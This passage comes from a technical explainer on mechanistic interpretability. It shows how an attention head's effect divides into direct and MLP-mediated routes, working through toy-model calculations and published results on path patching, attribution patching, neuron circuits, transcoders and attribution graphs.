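|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2 | 2 | 6 | | 4 | |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
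| MLP-mediated effect | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The neuron accounts for two thirds of the head's effect when e = 1 and half of it when e = 0, although the head and all the weights are the same. When e = 1, removing the head lowers the ReLU's input from 2 to 0, and the neuron's output falls by the same amount. When e = 0, the input falls from 1 to −1, but the output falls only from 1 to 0. If e were −1 or lower, the neuron would output 0 with or without the head, so the whole effect would be direct.

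The replacement value matters for the same reason. With e = 0, replacing h with a dataset average of 1 lowers the output by 3, of which 1 is direct and 2 goes through the neuron. Reducing h further, from 1 to 0, lowers the output by only 1 more, all of it direct. Using the average would therefore attribute two thirds of the effect to the neuron, while using zero would attribute half.

A statement such as "this head acts 60% through MLP layers" therefore needs to specify the set of prompts and the replacement value. It can also hide variation between prompts. If half the prompts have e = 1 and half have e = 0, the average MLP-mediated effect is 3 out of an average total of 5, or 60%, but the share isn't 60% on any individual prompt.

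Percentages of the total stop making sense when the direct and MLP-mediated effects have opposite signs, so the size of each effect in units of logit difference is more informative. If the neuron's weight were −1 instead of 2, then with e = 1 the direct effect would be 2, the MLP-mediated effect −2 and the total 0. Opposing effects also occur in real models. In Pythia-160M, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found neurons in the last MLP layer that wrote against the correct token and did so less strongly when the researchers replaced the output of a head in the layer before.

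### When the parts add up

In the toy model, as in any one-layer sequential model without a final LayerNorm, the direct and MLP-mediated effects add up to the total, however complicated the MLP is.

A final LayerNorm breaks the sum if the experimenter recomputes its scale in each run. Suppose, with e = 1, that the residual stream also has 8 units in a direction that does not affect the logit difference, and that the model divides everything by the length of the stream. The original logit difference is then 6/√(6² + 8²) = 0.6. The same replacement gives these drops:

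| | Scale recomputed | Scale fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Direct effect | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| MLP-mediated effect | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Remainder | 0.09 | 0 |

The remaining 0.09 arises because the final normalisation responds to both changes together. This model has no third route that could account for it. If the parts are meant to add up, they should be measured with the normalisation scale held fixed.

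When the head's output changes, so does the scale of the LayerNorm before each MLP layer. This changes the input to every neuron in the layer, including neurons that do not respond to the direction the head writes. Recomputing this LayerNorm includes the rescaling in the MLP route, which seems right if the question is what happens to the MLP layer when the head changes. Freezing the scale isolates the neurons that respond to what the head writes.

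Deeper models can leave a remainder even with every scale fixed. To see why, add a later head to the toy model. It sits between the first head and the neuron, and its output g is always half of h:

logit difference = h + g + 2·ReLU(h + g + e − 1)

In the original run, h = 2 and g = 1. Replacing h with 0 gives:

| Effect | e = 1 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 9 | 7 |
| Direct | 2 | 2 |
| MLP-mediated, with g frozen at 1 | 4 | 4 |
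| Through the later head, with the neuron frozen | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder | 2 | 0 |

With e = 1, the remaining 2 comes from the mixed route, where the first head changes the later head, which then changes the neuron. Steps 4 to 6 all block this route.

The same mixed route exists when e = 0, but the remainder is zero. Changing only the neuron's copy of g would still lower the logit difference by 2, but the change in step 5 already switches the neuron off, so the mixed route has no further effect. A zero remainder therefore does not show that a model has no mixed routes. Mixed routes whose effects oppose those of the other routes can also make the remainder negative.

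For a first-layer head of GPT-2 small, the remainder covers about 8.4 million mixed routes and any interactions between the MLP-only and head-only routes. If the remainder is large, the split into MLP layers and later heads leaves out much of what the head does. The experimenter can then patch particular mixed routes, for example by sending the head's replacement output to one later head and letting that head's new output reach only the MLP layers.

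The MLP-mediated effect also depends on the values at which the experimenter freezes the later heads. In the e = 0 column, the effect is 4 with g frozen at its original value of 1, but it would be 2 with g frozen at 0, its value after the replacement. Freezing later heads at their original values is more common, and it shows what the MLP layers would do if only the input they receive from the head changed.

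### What published "direct effects" freeze

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues describe path patching as four passes through the model. The first two record activations on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names. In the third, the experimenter replaces the chosen head's output with its output on the second sentence, keeps every other head's original output, and lets the model recompute its MLP layers and LayerNorms. The experimenter then saves the value that reaches a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head. The fourth pass runs on the original sentence, with the saved value inserted at the receiver and everything after it recomputed.

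They measure a head's direct effect on the logits by choosing the final state of the residual stream as the receiver. By that point, the change in the head's output has already passed through all the later MLP layers, so the direct effect they measure is the sum of steps 4 and 5.

This convention suits a study of how heads influence one another, but it cannot show whether a head writes the answer directly or through MLP neurons. Wang and colleagues also compared each name-mover head's output with the unembedding vectors of the names, a comparison that bypasses the MLP layers. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the average logit difference fell from about 3.6 to −1.1, but this result does not show which heads act through those layers.

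Code for this kind of path patching can separate the two routes by running the third pass twice, once with the MLP layers recomputed and once with them frozen. If the final scale is fixed, the difference between the two results is the effect that passes through the MLP layers.

Papers that use path patching do not always make clear what they freeze. The methods appendix of *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024), a study of how models complete syllogisms, describes "freezing non-targeted activations", which could fit either convention.

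McGrath and colleagues measure the direct effect by changing one variable and resetting all the others to their original values, so no later attention head or MLP layer can respond to the change.

The paper's formula for the indirect effect keeps the component itself at its original value and gives the later components their "ablation values". As written, the formula takes these values from a run on the other prompt. This differs from letting the later components respond to the changed head alone, because other parts of the model also differ between the prompts. In the one-neuron toy model, suppose h = 2 and e = 1 on the original prompt, but h = 0 and e = 2 on the other. The neuron outputs 2 on the original prompt and 1 on the other, so copying its value across lowers the model's output by 2. Changing only the h that the neuron receives lowers the model's output by 4. Step 5 therefore recomputes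 the MLP layers instead of copying their outputs from the run on the other prompt.

The word "indirect" can cause similar confusion. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as the cause and the head as the intermediate variable, as Vig and colleagues did. It defines a head's natural indirect effect as the drop caused by replacing the head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt and recomputing everything after it. This is the total effect in step 3.

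These conventions give three different numbers for the same head. The last column uses the toy model with a later head and e = 1:

| Source and its term | Later heads | Later MLP layers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues, direct effect | frozen | frozen | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues, direct effect | frozen | recomputed | 6 |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues, natural indirect effect | recomputed | recomputed | 9 |

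### How much the rest of the prompt matters

Instead of changing the head in a run on the original prompt, the experimenter could insert the head's original output into a run on the corrupted prompt. In the one-neuron model, let h = 2 and e = 1 on the original prompt, and h = 0 and e = 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the head in the original run lowers the logit difference from 6 to 0. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from 0 to 4. The direct effect is 2 both times, so the two total effects differ only because the neuron contributes 4 in the original run and 2 in the corrupted run.

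Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this discrepancy the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. If Y is the logit difference, the interaction is

INT = Y(original) − Y(corrupted, with original head) − Y(original, with corrupted head) + Y(corrupted)

which here is 6 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 2. They prove that it is zero if either the head or its bypass is the same on both prompts, or if the two changes have separate, additive effects on the output. For smooth activation functions, the interaction equals the change in the head multiplied by the change in the bypass and by the average curvature of the computation after them. It therefore tends to be small when the two prompts are similar. It is also zero when the later computation is linear over the range in question, as it is in the toy model whenever e stays at 1 or above.

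They measured the interaction for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 Mary-and-John prompts, each paired with a version containing three unrelated names. Restoring one name-mover head in the corrupted runs raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same head in the original runs lowered it by only 0.294. The head's direct contribution changes by the same vector in both cases, so apart from the scale of the final LayerNorm, the gap between these effects must come from how later heads and MLP layers respond. The experiment does not separate the effect through later heads from the effect through MLP layers.

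The ranking of heads changed as well. Across tasks in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two directions was:

| Task | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John | the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Mary and John | three unrelated names | 0.509 |

For the version with unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

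Using very similar prompts makes the interaction smaller, but it can also hide the mechanism. When heads were corrupted one at a time, none of the known circuit's four induction heads ranked in the top 26 with swapped names, but one ranked second with unrelated names. It seems better to choose prompts that expose the mechanism and to report the effects in both directions, giving the MLP-mediated part separately for each.

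Models built to test interpretability methods may make this problem look rarer than it is. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a tool that translates short programs into transformer weights. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input tested. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so changes to different variables mostly have separate effects. A method that divides effects correctly in such a model could still fail in a trained one.

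### Two inputs that share a neuron

The same kind of interaction makes it hard to divide the effect among several heads. Suppose a neuron's output is ReLU(A + B − 1), where A and B come from two heads and both equal 1. The neuron then outputs 1. Removing either A or B lowers the output by 1, to ReLU(0) = 0. Removing both also lowers it by 1, because the output cannot fall below zero. The separate effects of the two heads add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both.

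Both measurements are correct, because the neuron needs both inputs, but their sum does not measure the total MLP-mediated effect. Starting with both heads removed and restoring each head separately would give the opposite result. Either head alone leaves the neuron at zero, so the separate effects add up to 0 while the joint effect is still 1.

Another arrangement makes the credits too small even when the experimenter removes heads from the intact model. Let the two heads also write to the logit difference directly, and let the neuron subtract its output:

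logit difference = A + B − ReLU(A + B − 1)

With A = B = 1, the logit difference is 1. Removing either head alone leaves it at 1, because this removes both the head's direct contribution of 1 and the neuron's contribution of −1. Each head here therefore has a direct effect of 1 and an MLP-mediated effect of −1. Removing both heads lowers the logit difference to 0.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give a general formula for removing two components from the original run:

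effect of both = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

The cross-interaction is −1 in the first example and +1 in the second. For larger groups, the formula has a term for every pair, every triple and so on, so single-component scores are not enough to predict the effect of removing a group.

In GPT-2 small, they found negative cross-interactions for all 36 pairs between the S-inhibition heads and the earlier heads that supply them with information, with values from −0.004 to −0.503. The S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads away from the repeated name. Each head in a pair had a smaller effect when the other was missing, as in ReLU(A + B − 1), though here the dependence is mainly between heads in sequence. The effect of a whole group of heads can also change sign. Corrupting all the heads outside the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was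 intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted.

Averaging over the two orders of removal would give each input to ReLU(A + B − 1) a credit of 0.5, and these credits add up to the joint effect. But neither removal changes the output by 0.5. For a claim about which heads supply a neuron's input, the individual and joint effects together are more useful than each head's share of the joint effect.

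### Splitting an MLP layer's response

Another approach separates the interaction from the start. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, a paper from the AAAI conference, divide the input of an MLP layer into the output of the attention layer before it, attn(X), and the stream X that the attention layer received. They then write the response as

mlp(attn(X) + X) = mlp(attn(X)) + mlp(X) + Cps(X)

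The first term is what the MLP layer would output given only the attention output, and the second is what it would output given only X. The compensation term Cps(X) is whatever makes the two sides equal. An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), describes Cps(X) as the synergy of terms that pass through a nonlinear function together.

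For GPT-2 small, they go further and give each of the 12 heads in a layer its own MLP term. This requires a second kind of compensation. Leaving out biases and writing a_h for the output of head h, the two compensation terms are

- among the heads: mlp(Σ_h a_h) − Σ_h mlp(a_h)
- between the heads and the rest of the stream: mlp(X + Σ_h a_h) − mlp(X) − mlp(Σ_h a_h)

Each layer then consists of 29 parts: the unchanged stream, the 12 heads, the MLP layer's response to the stream, its separate responses to each of the 12 heads, the two compensation terms, and a bias term.

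In the one-neuron toy model, the neuron contributes f(h + e) to the logit difference, where f(z) = 2·ReLU(z − 1). With h = 2, the split gives:

| Part of the neuron's contribution | e = 1 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the head alone, f(h) | 2 | 2 |
| Response to the rest alone, f(e) | 0 | 0 |
| Compensation | 2 | 0 |
| Whole contribution, f(h + e) | 4 | 2 |

The response to the head alone is the same in both contexts, so the whole difference comes from the compensation term. Path patching in the original run removes both terms, so the MLP-mediated effect is 2 + 2 = 4 when e = 1 and 2 + 0 = 2 when e = 0. Splitting the effect this way also explains the double counting in ReLU(A + B − 1). Neither input has any effect alone, so the neuron's entire output of 1 is compensation, and removing either input removes all of it.

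The split always adds up exactly because the compensation terms absorb whatever the other terms miss, so its exactness is not evidence that the separate terms describe what the heads do in the model. They may not, because Chen and colleagues apply LayerNorm to each head's output separately before passing it to the MLP layer. If that output is a twentieth of the length of the full residual stream, normalising it alone makes it about 20 times as strong as it would be inside the stream. A neuron that barely responds to the head in the real model might then respond strongly, and the compensation terms would have to cancel the excess. Path patching avoids this problem because the MLP layer receives the full stream with only the head's contribution changed.

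The paths that Chen and colleagues study also leave out the compensation terms, because the edges of their graph connect only the other parts. In the toy model with e = 1, the path from the head through the neuron would get credit for 2 of the 4 units that disappear when the head is removed. For ReLU(A + B − 1), it would get no credit, even though the neuron depends on both heads. An analyst who uses the split should therefore report the size of the compensation alongside the head's own term, and measure both with the full model's LayerNorm scale.

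## Finding the neurons that carry a head's effect

A first-layer head in GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons after it, 3,072 in each of 12 MLP layers. Path patching gives a single number for the effect that passes through all of them. To explain that number, an analyst has to find the neurons responsible and work out what the head does to each one.

### Splitting the effect by neuron

In a one-layer model, a neuron carries a head's effect only if the head changes the neuron's input, that change alters the neuron's activation, and its output vector affects the two tokens' logits differently.

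Take a neuron n. As in direct logit attribution (DLA), the analyst multiplies the vector the neuron reads by the LayerNorm's γ, entry by entry, and calls the result r_n. A head with output a then contributes

c_n(a) = r_n · (a − ā) / σ_in

to the neuron's input, where σ_in is the divisor of the LayerNorm before the MLP layer. Replacing a with a′ changes the neuron's full input from z_n to

z_n′ = z_n − c_n(a) + c_n(a′)

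If w_n is the vector the neuron writes and σ is the divisor of the final LayerNorm, each unit of activation adds

m_n = (u_y − u_w) · (w_n − w̄_n) / σ

to the logit difference. The head's effect through this neuron, counted as a drop, is therefore

(g(z_n) − g(z_n′)) × m_n

where g is the activation function. The table applies this to five invented ReLU neurons, with zero as the replacement for the head's contribution:

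| Neuron | Input from the head | Input from the rest | Activation with the head | Activation without it | m_n | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The MLP-mediated effect is the sum of the last column, 2.3. Neuron B gets as much input from the head as neuron A but never activates. Neuron C writes against the correct token. The head helps by partly switching it off, so a search limited to neurons that the head activates would miss neuron C. Neuron E adds 5 to the logit difference, more than any other neuron, but none of that comes from the head.

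In a one-layer sequential model, this sum matches the result of path patching exactly if both LayerNorm scales stay fixed. If patching recomputes the scale before the MLP layer, z_n′ has to be calculated with the new divisor. If it also recomputes the final scale, the sum differs slightly from the patching result.

### Which heads supply a neuron's input

An analyst can also start from a neuron and measure how much of its input comes from each head. In a one-layer model, the terms c_n(a) fully account for the heads' contributions, because the rest of the input comes only from the embeddings and a constant. For example, the analyst can collect the texts that activate a neuron most and calculate the terms for each. If one head dominates, the analyst can split its term into contributions from the tokens it attends to and check whether those are the tokens one would expect.

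A head can supply a large share of a neuron's input without determining which texts activate it. For example, a neuron might receive 4 from one head on every text, 1 from a second head on some texts, and −4.5 from everything else. It activates only on texts where the second head contributes, even though the first head supplies four times as much. Subtracting each head's average contribution over a dataset fixes this, because the first head's constant 4 becomes zero.

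### Neurons with a gate

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron reads the residual stream twice. One read vector gives a gate value and another gives a value for the gate to multiply. In Llama models, the activation is

SiLU(P + p) × (Q + q)

where p and q are the head's contributions to the two values, P and Q are everyone else's, and SiLU(t) is t times a sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. Removing the head lowers the activation by

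SiLU(P + p)(Q + q) − SiLU(P)Q

A single dot product therefore no longer describes a head's effect on a neuron. If the head contributes only to the second value, its effect is SiLU(P) × q, so other components determine how much its contribution is scaled. If it contributes only to the gate, its effect is (SiLU(P + p) − SiLU(P)) × Q, and the sign of Q determines whether opening the gate raises or lowers the activation. The formula must include both read vectors, but the output side is unchanged.

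### What changes in deeper models

In a deeper model, the head can change a neuron's input through earlier MLP layers, and the neuron can affect the logits through later ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to the input of neuron P in layer 3. P's activation rises by 1, which adds 1 to the input of neuron Q in layer 8, and Q then adds 2 to the logit difference. Together P and Q carry the whole effect, but a search for neurons with both a large c_n(a) and a large m_n would miss them, because P doesn't directly affect either token's logit and the head doesn't directly affect Q's input.

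Multiplying each neuron's activation change from the path-patching run by m_n still gives values that add up exactly to the MLP-mediated effect with the final scale fixed. But this gives all the credit to the last neuron on each route, here Q. Freezing neurons one at a time gives P and Q equal credit, because freezing either one blocks the full effect of 2, but these results add up to 4. To describe the mechanism, the analyst has to report the chain from P to Q.

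### Gradient shortcuts

Testing neurons one at a time is slow because patching each combination of neuron and token position takes a separate run. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such combinations for DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching, introduced in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It treats the model as linear and multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Nanda estimates that, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes about 30,000 times less computation than real patching. He recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patching.

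For one head and one neuron, the estimate is

g′(z_n) × (c_n(a) − c_n(a′)) × G_n

where g′(z_n) is the slope of the activation function in the original run, and G_n is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the neuron's activation. In a one-layer model, G_n equals m_n. In a deeper model, it also includes what the neuron does through later layers, so the estimate would find neuron P in the example above. Edge attribution patching generalises this to any connection between two components, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

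The weak point is the slope. In the one-neuron toy model from the path-patching example, with e = 0, the logit difference is h + 2·ReLU(h − 1), and the experimenter replaces h = 2 with 0. The gradient gives a different answer depending on where the analyst takes it:

| | Direct effect | Effect through the neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Gradient taken at h = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
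| Gradient taken at h = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At h = 0 the neuron is off, so a small change in h doesn't affect its output, and the gradient estimate is zero. At h = 2 the neuron is on, and the gradient estimate includes a further fall in its output after the real output has reached zero. Both estimates are correct for the direct route, so gradient errors fall mostly on the MLP route. An analyst who compares the two routes with gradients can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the MLP route relative to the direct one.

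Overestimates also occur in trained models. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared edge attribution scores with the effects of real patching. The two were weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the scores were about twice as large as the true effects. For one outlying edge, they moved the activation gradually towards its corrupted value. The effect levelled off along the way, so a straight line from the starting point overestimated it.

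### Repairing the estimate

The simplest fix for a single neuron is to calculate its new activation exactly and use the gradient only for the computation after it. In the toy model, the activation falls from 1 to 0 and the gradient after the neuron is 2, so the estimate is 2, which is correct. This needs no extra run because the formula above gives z_n′. Kramár and colleagues likewise measure each neuron after its activation function, because this makes the rest of the computation more linear. They apply the same idea to attention, where the gradient is close to zero when a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. They recalculate the attention weights after changing a query or key, then use the gradient from there. In Pythia-12B, this fixed many cases where attribution patching had missed an important query or key.

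Integrated gradients, another fix, averages the gradient at several points between the two values. In the toy model, the neuron's slope is 0 for half the distance and 2 for the other half, so the average slope is 1, and multiplying it by the distance gives the correct effect of 2. This method needs one backward pass for each point.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term instead. With δ as the change in a component's output and H as the matrix of second derivatives of the score, the corrected estimate is

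gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

They also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, they found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the patch. Correcting for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. A version that takes several smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

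The correction assumes a smooth activation function, such as GELU or SiLU, and ReLU is not smooth. In the toy model, the second derivative is zero at both h = 0 and h = 2, so the one-step correction changes nothing and the reliability score is a perfect 0, although both gradient estimates are wrong. Taking several steps would help because some of them start on the other side of the bend. A smooth function with a sharp bend could cause similar errors, so real patching of the top-ranked neurons is still necessary.

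### When direct and indirect effects cancel

A gradient estimate can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. For example, a head with a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8 has a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

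Kramár and colleagues deal with this through a method called GradDrop, which is part of AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once for each layer and sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero each time. It then combines the results for component c as

(1 / (L − 1)) × Σ_ℓ |estimate for c with layer ℓ blocked|

where L is the number of layers. Dividing by L − 1 instead of L makes up for the pass that blocks the component's own layer, which always gives zero.

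Suppose the head above is in layer 2 of a five-layer parallel model, and its indirect effect passes only through the MLP in layer 4. Blocking layer 2 gives an estimate of 0, blocking layer 4 gives 2, and blocking any of the other three gives 0.02. The combined score is (2 + 3 × 0.02) / 4 = 0.515. This is further from the true total of 0.2 than the original estimate was, so GradDrop is not useful for measuring effects. It is useful for finding candidates, because the score ranks this head high enough for the experimenter to test it.

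To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop had recovered most clearly, on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, so the indirect effect must have nearly cancelled it. The third had no direct effect. Two indirect routes may have cancelled each other there, but we can't tell from the ratio. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation depended on the prompt.

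Blocking gradients can also separate the two routes. Blocking them at every later head and MLP layer gives an estimate of the direct effect, while blocking them only at later heads gives an estimate of the direct and MLP-mediated effects combined. This is the gradient version of freezing, and like any gradient estimate, it is less reliable for nonlinear neurons.

### Heads that activate next-token neurons

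In 2024, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* applied the input side of the decomposition to real models. It focused on next-token neurons, each of which has an output vector that closely matches the embedding of one token. The output side is easy to interpret for these neurons because a high activation favours that token.

The researchers took the 40 best-matching neurons in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large. For each neuron, they kept the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most. On each of those prompts, they calculated the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's read vector, and called a head active if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average.

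Some heads were active only in particular contexts. One fed a neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". A neuron for "number" received input from one head in phrases about rankings ("peaked at number one") and from another in phrases about identification ("passport number"). Several heads were active only when the text repeated an earlier phrase and the neuron's token was about to follow it again. Induction heads behave this way, so even a head that seems to copy a token may act partly through a neuron.

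GPT-4 wrote a description of when each head was active, then used it to classify new prompts. With 20 prompts per neuron, the average score was 0.575, while random guessing would score about 0.5. The clear examples are therefore not typical of the heads in the study.

The researchers also zeroed heads and measured the probability of the neuron's token. This probability fell more when the head was active on the prompt than when it was not, with p-values from about 10⁻⁵ in GPT-2 Small to 10⁻²³ in GPT-2 Large. The drops were small compared with the original probabilities, which the researchers attribute to similar heads or backup heads.

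This is good evidence that the heads help to predict the token, but weaker evidence that they do so through the neuron, because zeroing a head also removes its direct contribution and its effect on every other neuron. Freezing the next-token neuron while zeroing the head would have shown how much of the drop the neuron accounted for. The head score also has a problem in the Pythia models that the paper tested. Its formula includes heads in the neuron's own layer, which feed the neuron in GPT-2 but cannot in Pythia, where each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel.

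### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers had concluded that single neurons were the wrong unit of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) tested whether neurons could work as well as SAE features.

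They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 neurons. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are" instead of "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the logit difference in 300 pairs of sentences. On 40 new pairs, they kept the top neurons and replaced all the others with their average activations. About 100 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced its full behaviour almost perfectly. Results in two Gemma 2 models were similar.

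Two choices made the circuits this small. Arora and colleagues measured neurons at their activations, whereas earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes all the neurons. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP holds the attention weights, the LayerNorm divisors and the sigmoid inside each SiLU at their recorded values, then takes gradients.

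With those values fixed, a gated neuron is still a product of two factors that both depend on the residual stream, so multiplying each input by its gradient would count the product twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. For example, if P = 5, p = 5, Q = 2 and q = 0, the activation is about 20. The plain gradient method gives the head 10 and everything else 30. Halving gives 5 and 15, which add up to 20. Removing the head would lower the activation by about 10, though, so RelP's scores divide up the output correctly but do not predict the effect of removing a component.

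The scores are still good enough to rank components. On a benchmark where methods select circuits of whole heads and MLP layers, RelP and edge attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection. Edge attribution patching did this well even though Syed and colleagues had found that its individual scores were poor estimates.

The 100-neuron result shows that the neurons' contribution to subject–verb agreement is concentrated in a few of them, which is useful to know before tracing what the heads send to those neurons. It does not show that agreement depends more on MLP layers than on heads. The heads are not part of the circuit, so they keep running while the experimenters average out neurons. The faithfulness score also subtracts the model's performance with every neuron averaged out, which includes the effect of whatever the heads write directly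 to the logits.

Arora and colleagues also traced connections between neurons. They measured one neuron's direct effect on another by blocking gradients at the MLP layers between them, and its total effect by letting those gradients through. Circuits based on direct effects reproduced the model's behaviour better than those based on total effects, reaching over 80% with about 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons.

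In a second task, the chat version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions. Attention heads must carry the information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but this kind of circuit shows them only as connections between neurons.

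### Replacing neurons with learned features

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer with many more hidden units, of which only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

features(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output(x) = W_dec features(x) + b_dec

and train it to match the original layer's output while keeping most features at zero. An SAE only describes the activations at one point in the model, while a transcoder imitates the computation from the MLP layer's input to its output.

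Each feature has a vector it reads, f_enc, and a vector it writes, f_dec, just as a neuron does. A head's contribution to a feature's input is therefore the dot product of the head's output with f_enc. For source token s and current token t, this contribution is

A_ts × (W_O W_V x_s) · f_enc

The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation times f_dec · f_enc. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same on every prompt. With an SAE, the connection across an MLP layer depends on which neurons are active, so an analyst has to recalculate it for each prompt.

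Dunefsky and colleagues used these formulas to infer what one feature in GPT-2 small responds to without reading the text that activates it. On one prompt, its strongest inputs from the current token were semicolon features. Attention heads brought in features for surnames, years and an opening bracket from earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons inside citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". In this example, the heads supply context that an MLP feature combines with the current token, and a DLA score for the heads would not reveal that role.

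They also compared transcoder features with the neurons of one MLP layer on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a year later than the first. They kept only the units whose activations varied most and zeroed the rest. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the model's performance than neurons did. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, and even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

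The apparent conflict with the result of Arora and colleagues may come from the many differences between the two studies. One chose units by variance in a single layer of an older model without gated MLPs, and the other chose them by estimated effect across all layers of a newer, gated model. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAEs, not transcoders. Neurons are better suited to claims about a particular head because they are part of the model. A path through a transcoder feature shows what the transcoder does in place of the MLP, and the transcoder's approximation error can hide part of the head's effect.

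### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

An attribution graph extends this method to a whole prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its connections show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the logits. Researchers at Anthropic built these graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers.

The method holds the attention weights at their recorded values while calculating the connections. A head then multiplies each source token's vector by a fixed matrix and a fixed attention weight, so the contributions of different features add together. Without this step, a feature could also change where a head attends, and the softmax that produces the attention weights would make that feature's effect depend on all the other features.

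The graphs can show both routes by which a head affects the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question with "B", features on the earlier "B" token connected directly to the "B" logit and also to "say B" features at the end of the prompt, which raised the same logit. The direct connection passes only through attention heads, while the other passes through the substitute for an MLP layer.

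But Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that neither connection explains why the model chose B, since the heads could have copied A or C in the same way. Freezing the attention weights removes the step that selects among A, B and C. It would also hide the effect of the S-inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit, which act by changing later heads' queries.

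Their extension adds two calculations. To explain where a head attends, they use the fact that its attention score, before the softmax, is a dot product of a query and a key. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (W_Q v_i) · (W_K v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and v_i are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, and a_j and v_j are the activation and vector of a feature at the key position. In the multiple-choice example, the largest terms involved "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B.

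To show which heads carry a connection, they calculate a "head loading" for each head from its value and output matrices and its attention weight. This is difficult with transcoders, because two distant features can be connected by too many routes through successive heads. They therefore place SAE features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer and splits into an attention part, an MLP part and a part that the residual stream carries forward unchanged. The drawback is that the MLP part, which was linear with transcoders, no longer is, and it may hold only for the prompt being studied.

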